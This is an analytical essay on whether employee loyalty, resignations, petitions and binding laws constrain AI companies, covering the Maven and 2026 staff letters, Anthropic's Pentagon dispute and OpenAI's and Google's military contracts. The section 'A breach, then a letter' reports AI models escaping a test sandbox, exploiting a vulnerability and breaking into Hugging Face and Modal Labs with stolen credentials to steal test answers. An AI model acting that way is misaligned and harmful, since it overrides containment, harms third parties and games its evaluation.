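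There are other reasons for caution in applying the survey to AI. About 60% of the wrongdoing concerned waste, and only 4% involved a danger to public health or safety. Federal employees also have no shares in their employer to lose. People who kept quiet may have stressed their loyalty afterwards to justify themselves. To reduce that last problem, Dungan and colleagues asked 150 online workers about their attitudes before mentioning whistleblowing, and then about what they would do if they saw something unethical at work. Loyalty again predicted less willingness to report it and concern for others predicted more, and they were the only two of the 14 factors that made a significant difference. When the same people guessed what would matter most, they put protection from reprisal near the top and ranked the two moral concerns ninth and eleventh.

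### Trusting a company for the people who work there

Outsiders can't see most of what happens inside an AI company, so they may judge it by who has chosen to work there. When Leike, a well-informed critic of OpenAI, left it for Anthropic in May 2024, he seemed to be vouching for Anthropic. His move was reasonable evidence about the company at the time, but that evidence becomes weaker every time Anthropic changes its policies, unless outsiders know what he thinks of the changes.

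The presence of good people at a company is reassuring only if they would leave when things went wrong. Suppose a conscientious researcher has a 90% chance of staying in a given year at a careful company and a 10% chance of staying at a reckless one. If she is still there at the end of the year, the odds that the company is careful go up ninefold. But if she follows Hirschman's reasoning and has an 80% chance of staying at the reckless company because she thinks it needs her, her staying multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which makes it very weak evidence that the company is careful.

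The people who admire her may not make this adjustment. Journalists and officials may look less closely at a company whose staff they respect, and customers may assume that someone inside would have objected to anything serious. This would reduce the chance that anyone notices a breach, which is part of the rough formula for when a promise holds. The researcher need not be dishonest for this to happen. She might argue against the company's plans every week, but if she does it in private, outsiders see only that she has stayed.

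Outsiders can withdraw the credit they give a company, however, if they notice a commercial motive. Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* describes research by Lea Cassar and Stephan Meier in which workers thought better of companies that gave to charity than of companies that did so after market research had shown a business benefit. Meier gives the example of hotels that cite the environment as their reason for not washing towels every day, when guests may suspect that the hotels want to save money. But the safety advocates who came to criticize Anthropic had followed it closely for years, and most of its customers probably had not.

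### Spending the credit from a good deed

Psychologists call people's tendency to feel freer to do something bad after doing something good "moral licensing." List and Momeni, in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, tested whether an employer's good deeds could have this effect on its workers. They hired more than 3,000 people on Mechanical Turk to transcribe images and paid part of the wages in advance. Workers could easily cheat by keeping the money and doing nothing, or by reporting that a legible image was unreadable. Some workers read that the firm would donate to a UNICEF education program.

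Workers who read about the donation were 20% more likely to cheat. When List and Momeni described it as a gift made on the workers' behalf, the number of cheaters was 30% higher than in the control group, according to Chicago Booth. That fits the licensing explanation, since these workers had the most reason to feel they had done good themselves. The later journal version of *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* reports an overall effect of 24%, based on more than 1,500 workers.

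In a second experiment, List and Momeni paid for the donations out of wages. Cheating rose by 25% when they redirected 5% of the wage and by 53% when they redirected 29%. These increases are harder to attribute to moral licensing, because workers who resent a pay cut may also cheat.

Other researchers found that an employer's good deeds can make workers behave better. In a survey by Burbano and Chiles (2018), full-time US workers were less inclined to say they would lie to a socially responsible employer, because they felt a stronger moral obligation to it. Such statements are weaker evidence than the behavior List and Momeni observed. But a firm that List and Momeni's workers barely knew had already paid them some of the money, and salaried employees seldom have such an easy chance to cheat.

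Licensing may also depend on why people did the good deed. Sam Yam and three colleagues surveyed managers and their subordinates in China and the United States, according to Chicago Booth. Employees who helped colleagues because of outside pressure came to feel entitled, which led them to behave badly later, while those who helped without such pressure did not. At an AI company, the risk would then be greater among people who go along with a safety culture because their managers expect it than among those who joined because they believed in it.

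None of these workers was protecting an employer from scrutiny, and those who cheated in List and Momeni's experiment were taking money from theirs. The experiment supports the idea that people can treat a good deed as permission for a bad one. That idea would apply to AI companies only if employees felt licensed to neglect the public's interests, and if outsiders excused a company's bad deeds because of its good ones, as people do with their own.

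Someone impressed by Anthropic's refusal of the US military's terms might forgive it for dropping the pause pledge, although the refusal doesn't make up for the lost pledge. But a reputation for safety can also make people angrier when a company falls short, because they expect more of it. To find out which reaction is more common, researchers would have to show people the same broken promise by companies with different reputations.

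## The case that only rules binding every company can work

Suppose loyalty to stated values works as its supporters hope. An AI company's staff and customers notice a broken promise, threaten to leave and force the company to hold back a dangerous model for a year. Its rivals sign up its impatient customers and release a similar model within months, so the public is hardly safer even though the company kept its word.

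Some people conclude that staff and users should put their effort into laws, or agreements among companies, that bind every developer at once. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explained that everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but any company that slows down alone risks losing to its competitors.

In a hypothetical case, each of two companies gains $1 billion by racing ahead, whatever the other does, and loses $1.5 billion if the other races. If both race, each ends up $500 million worse off than if both had slowed down. In the earlier example, the threat of resignations and lost sales gave a breach an expected cost of $350 million. With that threat, each company still gains $650 million by racing, so both race. If each also faced a $700 million fine for racing, neither would. The fine would not be enough without the threat,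 but it makes up two-thirds of the combined deterrent. The penalties under California's SB 53 are far smaller than $700 million.

### Why boycotts fall short and votes can succeed

In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) worked out when each kind of pressure succeeds, using pollution as their example. In their model, many small firms each do harm worth h to the world, and each could avoid it by paying a fixed cost δ. Society gains from a clean-up whenever h is larger than δ. Nobody suffers enough of the harm personally to act out of self-interest, but some people care about others, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much each person does. Someone with a λ of 0.1 would pay up to $1 to do other people $10 of good.

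Managers choose whichever technology gives their firm the higher market value. Consumers decide whether to boycott dirty products, and investors decide whether to sell dirty firms' shares or keep them and vote for a clean-up.

When a share ν of consumers boycotts dirty products, the price of those products falls and everyone else buys more of them. The number of firms that clean up is

n = νN − δν(1 − ν)/τ

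where N is the number of firms per consumer and τ is how steeply the price falls as people buy more. The first term is what the boycotters would achieve if nobody filled the gap, and the second is what the other customers undo. Suppose N is 1, cleaning up costs 4, the harm is 20 and τ is 10. If a fifth of consumers boycott, only 13.6% of firms clean up. If half do, 40% of firms clean up.

People also have to be willing to join. A clean product costs 4 more than a dirty one, and a consumer will pay that only if

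(λh − δ)(N − δ/τ) + (νδ/τ)(2λh − δ) ≥ δ²/(2τ)

With these figures, the first boycotter needs a λ of about 0.27. Once half of consumers have joined, a λ of 0.2 is enough, because each additional boycotter then leads more firms to clean up. A boycott can therefore snowball. But if everybody's λh is below three quarters of δ, which here means a λ below 0.15, nobody boycotts and no firm cleans up, even though a clean-up would do five times as much good as it costs. Divestment has the same weakness, because investors who don't care buy the shares that others sell.

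Voting is different. If a clean-up goes to a binding vote, a shareholder who owns 1/r of the firm supports it when

−δ/r + λ[h − (1 − 1/r)δ] > 0

The first term is her own loss, and the bracket contains the harm avoided minus the other shareholders' losses. If she owns a millionth of the firm, she loses 0.000004 and the net benefit to others is about 16, so a λ of one four-millionth is enough. As her holding shrinks toward zero, the condition approaches h > δ. A majority who care only slightly will therefore choose the clean-up whenever the harm it avoids exceeds its cost. Broccardo and colleagues compare this to a tax, because shareholders who voted against the clean-up also pay for it. The result is the same if shareholders vote on all firms at once.

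Broccardo and colleagues illustrate the difference with DuPont, which in 1984 chose to release a toxic chemical into the Ohio River. Incinerating it would have cost $19 million and avoided harm worth $350 million. A family that owned about 20% of DuPont would have lost $3.8 million from incineration, and would have voted for it only with a λ above roughly 0.01. An investor with $500,000 spread across the whole stock market would have lost 19 cents. They stress that they have no evidence the family took part in the decision.

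This supports the case for binding rules, since a law also makes everyone pay. Broccardo and colleagues compare shareholder votes to referendums in Switzerland and California. But they think shareholder votes have some advantages over laws, partly because companies can escape a law by moving and can spend heavily to defeat a referendum.

They also acknowledge that boycotts can change what people care about, an effect their model leaves out. In one study they cite, 24 of 90 boycotts at least partly achieved their aims, and other research suggests that successful boycotts mostly work by damaging a company's reputation in the media.

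### How AI companies differ from the polluters

Broccardo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to workers who refuse to join dirty firms. They expect such refusals to work better than consumer boycotts when the workers are highly qualified and hard to replace. In the example above, that would mean a larger τ; with a τ of 40, a fifth of workers could clean up 18.4% of firms instead of 13.6%. Enough objectors facing one dominant employer can even force it to clean up without losing anything themselves. The frontier AI companies are few and compete for scarce researchers, so the model's results are too pessimistic for their staff, though probably less so for their users.

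Other differences make leaving look weaker. In the model, each firm that cleans up removes its own share of the harm. With AI, the restraint of other companies may achieve little if the least careful one loses control of a dangerous AI system. In the model, δ is also the same whether one firm cleans up or all do, whereas an AI company loses far more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with the others.

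Voting has problems too. The model assumes that everyone knows h, but people disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Small shareholders also can't outvote someone who controls the company. Broccardo and colleagues mention that Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Facebook, now Meta. Anthropic's founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters after the company lists its shares. Employee petitions aren't binding, so people who want a binding decision have to look to governments, though no government can bind companies everywhere.

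### A breach, then a letter

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the models broke out of their closed test environment and used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet. To steal the answers to the test, they then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, using stolen credentials and further exploits. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own testing until days later. Axios reported that the models had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs.

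OpenAI's safety policy includes a "critical" risk level at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. Several outside experts thought the models might have reached that level, but Nolan reported that OpenAI had not confirmed this.

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. A week later, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that AI could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

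The signers asked only for the means to arrange a slowdown later, though headlines presented their request as a call for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signers he had talked to did not want a pause.

The list had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). Anthropic accounted for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Most of these signatures were there on the first day, so the organizers had evidently gathered them privately before publishing.

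That evening Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, compared the signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduced his figures:

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

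LinkedIn is a rough guide to staff numbers. If Fortune's figure of 2,500 employees is right, about 22% of Anthropic's staff had signed. Either way, signing was much more common at Anthropic than at its rivals.

The signers included Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders and Anthropic's Jan Leike. OpenAI's chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety also signed, as did Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Mowshowitz found the absence of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, conspicuous.

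Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on how to do so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the wording.

### What changed afterwards

Axios reported that Altman also said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. These were real changes in practice, but Altman attributed the pause to the breach, so the letter deserves little credit for it. Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model came four months later and had several other possible causes.

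The executives' own demands grew stronger. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed him. In July Hassabis had already proposed a standards body that would test new models before their general release, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law in November for the leading companies. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies, and it would let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. Congress had not passed such a law by early December.

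The companies' endorsements count as acknowledgements on the ladder of outcomes. But the signers had asked the government to act, and their employers gave up very little by supporting that request.

### Employee pressure or company lobbying?

A petition pressures executives when it demands something they would rather not do. Amodei signed this one, and OpenAI helped write it. It contained no threat to leave and gave executives no new reason to think that anyone would. It looks more like lobbying by an industry whose staff agree with their leaders than like employee pressure on the companies.

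That description doesn't fit every signer, though. Almost a quarter of the first-day signers withheld their names, including some at Anthropic and OpenAI, which is odd if they were only agreeing with their bosses. They may have feared online abuse or how colleagues or future employers would react.

The signers also disagreed about what should come next. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies had to coordinate a slowdown "to survive". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed despite opposing any stop. The letter was vague enough for all of them to sign, which Mowshowitz considered deliberate and wise. The vagueness brought in more signatures, but it also let executives decide for themselves what their employees had asked for. Nate Soares of the Machine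 Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, welcomed the letter but thought it badly understated the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately.

Critics suspect a commercial motive. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means companies getting regulators to serve company interests. Anthropic had faced a similar charge in June, when it suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by stressing their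 dangers.

Suspicion has a reasonable basis. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it can pay for outside testing, but a start-up could find the same requirements much harder to meet. Rules covering every developer might also restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which compete with Anthropic's. Four days before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, companies including Nvidia and Amazon published a letter defending such models. Willison counted 235 signatories, including OpenAI, which signed later.

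Amodei's defenders can reply that his plan applies to the leading companies and would let the government stop Anthropic's own training. The proposed wait would most hurt whichever company was furthest ahead. Employees of rival companies also signed the July letter, and they can't all expect the same rules to give their company an advantage over the others. These points answer the claim that Anthropic is trying to hold back its main competitors, but not the claim that the leaders as a group would gain from keeping newcomers out. A good test is whether a company supports rules that would burden it more than its competitors, and keeps supporting them once they are close to becoming law.

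### The 2024 letter on California's SB 1047

An earlier staff letter comes closer to passing that test. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged California Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so many of the signers were publicly contradicting their current or former employers.

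Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, counts Anthropic among the bill's opponents too. Anthropic did oppose the original version, but after legislators amended it, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill later that same month. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, which Lansing calls far weaker.

The employees lost, and there is no evidence that their letter helped produce the weaker law. The 2026 letter attracted more than ten times as many signatures and had the companies' support, but it asked for much less. AI had also become more alarming by then, and the companies had grown, so the difference in signatures doesn't show that employees sign only what their bosses approve of. Even so, employees who press a government for a law their employers dislike must overcome the companies' lobbyists as well as the government's own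 doubts.

Readers of Mowshowitz's post on the 2026 letter disagreed about whether governments would listen. One argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on managers, as when OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return in 2023. The same reader added that physicists who petitioned against nuclear weapons had little influence, even though they had built the weapons. Another, who sometimes talks to policymakers, thought such letters were extremely useful because they give officials cover to act.

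Employees at AI companies may also do best to use their leverage to get a law while they still have it, because the law could outlast that leverage. Mowshowitz expects them to lose it over time. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, according to Axios. If AI also takes over more of the research, a company will have less to fear from researchers who resign.

### Can a company slow down alone?

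When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, it recast some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. In June it proposed a pause that would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, with checks that they had done so. According to a Fudan University summary, Anthropic believes that one laboratory pausing alone would achieve much less.

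In October, Anthropic made public its plans to sell shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Nolan found a warning in the same prospectus that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators on its own but would take the other steps to slow AI development only if the whole industry did. He also reported that Anthropic's core business plan was "closing the loop", or getting AI systems to improve themselves, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. Three months earlier, its chief executive had signed a letter warning that automated AI research might advance faster than humans could control it.

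When a company warns in its prospectus that it could lose to rivals, investors can see what it thinks it must do to compete, and so can employees who joined because of its safety promises. The warning isn't a forecast, because companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable danger.

Still, the claim that no company can slow down alone is too strong. OpenAI paused training, and Anthropic delayed a model and refused the US military's terms, although a rival could take the military work instead. Companies can evidently withstand short delays and some refusals, but nobody has shown that one could stop for a year.

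The claim is also convenient for the companies. An executive who promises to slow down if everyone else does gives up nothing as long as one competitor refuses. Employees who accept this reasoning may stop asking what their own company could do now, in which case their loyalty again shields it from scrutiny. They could avoid this by asking the company which bills it would support and what precautions it would take in the meantime.

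### Where the three positions disagree

The evidence from AI companies can help to decide between the three positions on five points:

1. **Whether petitions work.** If loyalty disciplines companies, executives should give way when enough valuable employees object, and the change should last. If it shields them, employees should usually settle for a reply or a small concession. Advocates of binding rules expect real concessions, but only until a competitor takes advantage of them.
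2. **Whether resignations cost a company anything.** The threat to leave has force only if the company struggles to replace people or loses something else when they go. If new recruits quickly fill the gap, resignations mainly remove critics.
3. **What staff are loyal to.** Employees loyal to a safety promise have a reason to turn against a company that breaks it. Those loyal to its leaders, or to the value of their shares, have a reason to defend it.
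4. **Whether employees can know and speak.** Nobody can object to a breach they haven't heard about, and a contract or the fear of dismissal may silence those who have. Binding rules depend on this as well, because regulators often need insiders to tell them what happened.
5. **Whether users react.** Customers might leave over a broken promise in numbers large enough for executives to notice, or they might not care. If they simply move to a rival that made no promise in the first place, the advocates of binding rules have the better argument.

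## Whether companies give way to staff petitions, and for how long

The best-known successful staff petition at an AI developer is still the one Google employees signed in 2018. In March they learned that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. In April, according to Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, 3,000 of them signed an open letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. The signers were roughly 3.5% of the about 85,000 people employed by Alphabet, Google's parent company. Several employees resigned in protest. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI Principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

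The signers got most of what they wanted. Google let the contract run out instead of cancelling it, and it remained free to do other military work. But it had changed its practice, and in October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles. It also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it may have given up less for its principles than it seems.

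Belfield attributes the success of such protests to AI researchers' strong shared culture and the shortage of people with their skills. He quotes Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who said that there weren't enough researchers to go around and that the best thing they could do was "vote with their feet".

Google also faced pressure from outside the company. The press covered the letter widely, and Belfield points out that companies selling mainly to consumers are more sensitive to public opinion. Maven was also a small contract for a company of Google's size. Leaked emails suggested that it would bring in about $15 million a year at first, although Google hoped for up to $250 million later. One would expect a petition to work in this situation, where a company risks losing many valuable engineers over a contract that brings in little immediate revenue.

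After winning on one project, Google's staff had to petition again over another. In August 2018 they found out about Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and wrote another open letter. Two employees who circulated it warned that relying on individuals to organize against each new project amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

### How long the weapons pledge lasted

Google's weapons pledge lasted 80 months. The company removed it from its public website in February 2025, according to Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI.

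Google's pledge lasted more than six years, well past the one-year test for a lasting change. But Google dropped it after OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all opened their models to US defense agencies, which is what advocates of binding rules would predict. The petition still achieved something, because Google stayed out of weapons work, at least by its own account, for years in which it might otherwise have built a large business there.

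### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic kept two promises about military use in 2026 without any known petition from its staff, though this hurt the company considerably. The Pentagon had awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

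In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each refusal. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The US government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he objected only that current AI was too unreliable. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, so this refusal could end as the models improve.

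On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to cooperate. That same day, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development while defending two other safety promises. Keeping those two mainly endangered its business with the government and defense contractors, a smaller risk than falling behind its rivals.

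Amodei refused the terms two days later, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk and announced that defense contractors could not do any business with it. The formal notice in early March was narrower. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

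Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, did not give Anthropic credit for its stand. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*, she said Amodei had "caused this mess". She argued that Anthropic had led the industry in exaggerating what the technology could do and was now warning against using it.

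### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had acted under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. The government had argued that it could no longer trust the company. Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would sabotage its models, and noted that it had no backdoor access to Claude once the military was using it. She also found the government's behavior inconsistent with real fear, because Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential to national security days before he declared Anthropic a risk, and his department kept negotiating with the company afterwards.

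On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority concluded the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. The judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

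Lin's ruling remained in effect, but the Pentagon could still keep Claude out under the law that the appeals court had considered. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch.

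Anthropic's refusals are the clearest case of an AI company keeping its word when that was expensive. It told the appeals court that the designation could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. By early December it had kept refusing for nine months, under about as much pressure as a government can put on a supplier.

It is much harder to tell whether the staff influenced the refusal. Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Many employees had joined for that purpose, and executives may have expected resignations if they gave in. Hirschman's threat of exit may therefore have worked before anyone left. It is equally possible that Amodei and his colleagues believed what they said and would have refused even if employees had been indifferent.

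### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and employees at both companies tried to stop their employers from accepting the terms Anthropic had refused. In an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", they asked their leaders to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted more than 450 signers in the first days, almost 400 of them from Google. About half withheld their names. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at nearly 1,000.

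The signers were a small share of each company's workforce. Alphabet employs about 190,000 people, so even 1,000 signers from Google would have been about 0.5%. The 50 or so early signers from OpenAI were also about 0.5% of its July headcount on LinkedIn, though OpenAI probably had fewer staff in February. Google's signers had some senior support. More than 100 of the company's AI employees wrote separately to Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, to ask for the same limits, according to The Decoder. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Dean was among more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees who backed Anthropic in court in March.

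The signers had noticed the same difficulty as the advocates of binding rules, and wrote that the Pentagon's strategy of dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand". If both workforces were known to object, each company could be more confident that the other would keep refusing. But xAI had already agreed that week to provide its models for classified work, and the signers had no way to punish a company that gave in.

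Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff on 27 February that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. That same day, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified systems "for all lawful purposes".

### How OpenAI's contract changed

OpenAI maintained that its contract had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. It published part of the text on 28 February and added new language on 2 March. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains both versions:

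| Subject | Published on 28 February | Added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" | No intentional use for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" |
| Data bought from brokers | No mention | Deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired" personal data falls under the ban |
| The NSA and other Pentagon intelligence agencies | Must follow existing surveillance law | The Pentagon affirms that they will not use the service without a new agreement |
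| Autonomous weapons | AI may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |
| Other uses | Allowed for "all lawful purposes" | No change |

The first version of OpenAI's Pentagon deal had two obvious gaps. It banned only unconstrained monitoring, so monitoring under some constraint was allowed, and data that brokers sell to anyone might not have counted as private. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reported that the original wording would have left location records, browsing histories and financial information open to use.

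The second version directly covers bought data, but "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for argument. If analysts searched a large database for foreign suspects and collected the records of thousands of Americans along the way, the Pentagon could say it never meant to monitor them. The commitment about the NSA is also less firm than it looks. OpenAI wrote that work for such agencies would need a new agreement, but Altman described the requirement as "a follow-on modification", which sounds easier to obtain.

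OpenAI added nothing about weapons. It argued that the military could not run autonomous weapons on its models anyway, because the contract allows access only through the cloud and such weapons would need a model on the device. The written ban depends partly on the Pentagon's own policy, though OpenAI said the contract tied the Pentagon to the policies in force at signing.

The signers had asked OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's demands. They got a contract with a better surveillance clause, which is a stated concession on one of their two subjects. Outsiders have almost no way to check whether the clause changed what the military does, because the work is classified.

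### Why OpenAI gave ground

Altman first explained the amendment in a message to employees, where he admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He also arranged a company-wide meeting for the next day. That suggests he was worried about the staff, some of whom had publicly questioned the contract. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar.

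Other employees had vouched for the contract. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that the agreement did not permit the analysis of bulk data bought from brokers, and the head of the company's national security partnerships said that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do it. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quoted both in its criticism of the deal. Both may have been sincere, but outsiders give weight to a safety researcher's word, and two days later OpenAI added language on that point. Until then, loyal and well-informed employees had made the contract look safer than its text was.

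Some angry users also cancelled their ChatGPT accounts and moved to Claude, and The Decoder credited both them and the staff with getting OpenAI's attention.

Outside criticism shaped much of the amendment's content. Amodei had described the problem of bought data in his statement of 26 February, and critics then found the same gap in OpenAI's contract. Staff and users may have persuaded Altman that he had to act, but the new language follows the critics' objections almost point by point.

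The Pentagon also had to agree, and it had a reason to because it was trying to show that Anthropic had been unreasonable. One of its officials told Axios that the new language proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". OpenAI kept the contract, the Pentagon kept its supplier, and neither had to give up much. The concession is therefore weaker evidence of employee power than one that hurt the company would be.

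### Google signs anyway

Google's staff protested under similar conditions two months later and got less. On 27 April more than 560 employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work* reported their argument that being close to the technology made them responsible for preventing its most dangerous uses. A day later Google confirmed it had signed a deal allowing the Pentagon to use its Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose". Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* dated the contract change to the same Monday as the letter, so the negotiations must have been almost over before most employees signed the letter.

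The petition eventually drew about 1,000 signatures, or roughly 0.5% of Alphabet's staff, compared with 3.5% for the Maven petition. Google told employees in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the closest thing to an answer was an internal memo about military partnerships. The memo didn't explicitly acknowledge the deal, so it barely counts as an acknowledgement on the ladder of outcomes.

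The contract states that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, wrote that Google could not veto any use and had promised to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought that OpenAI's contract appeared to guarantee some protection against mass surveillance that Google's did not. He added that OpenAI had published only part of the contract and that other clauses might undo that protection.

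In February, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop swarms of voice-controlled drones after an internal ethics review, The Next Web reported. The April letter came too late to have caused this, but the review may have reflected the staff's known views, or the executives may have had their own doubts. The withdrawal at least suggests that Google still distinguished between building a weapon and supplying a general model, although its employees can't see whether the military is using a model for weapons work on a classified network.

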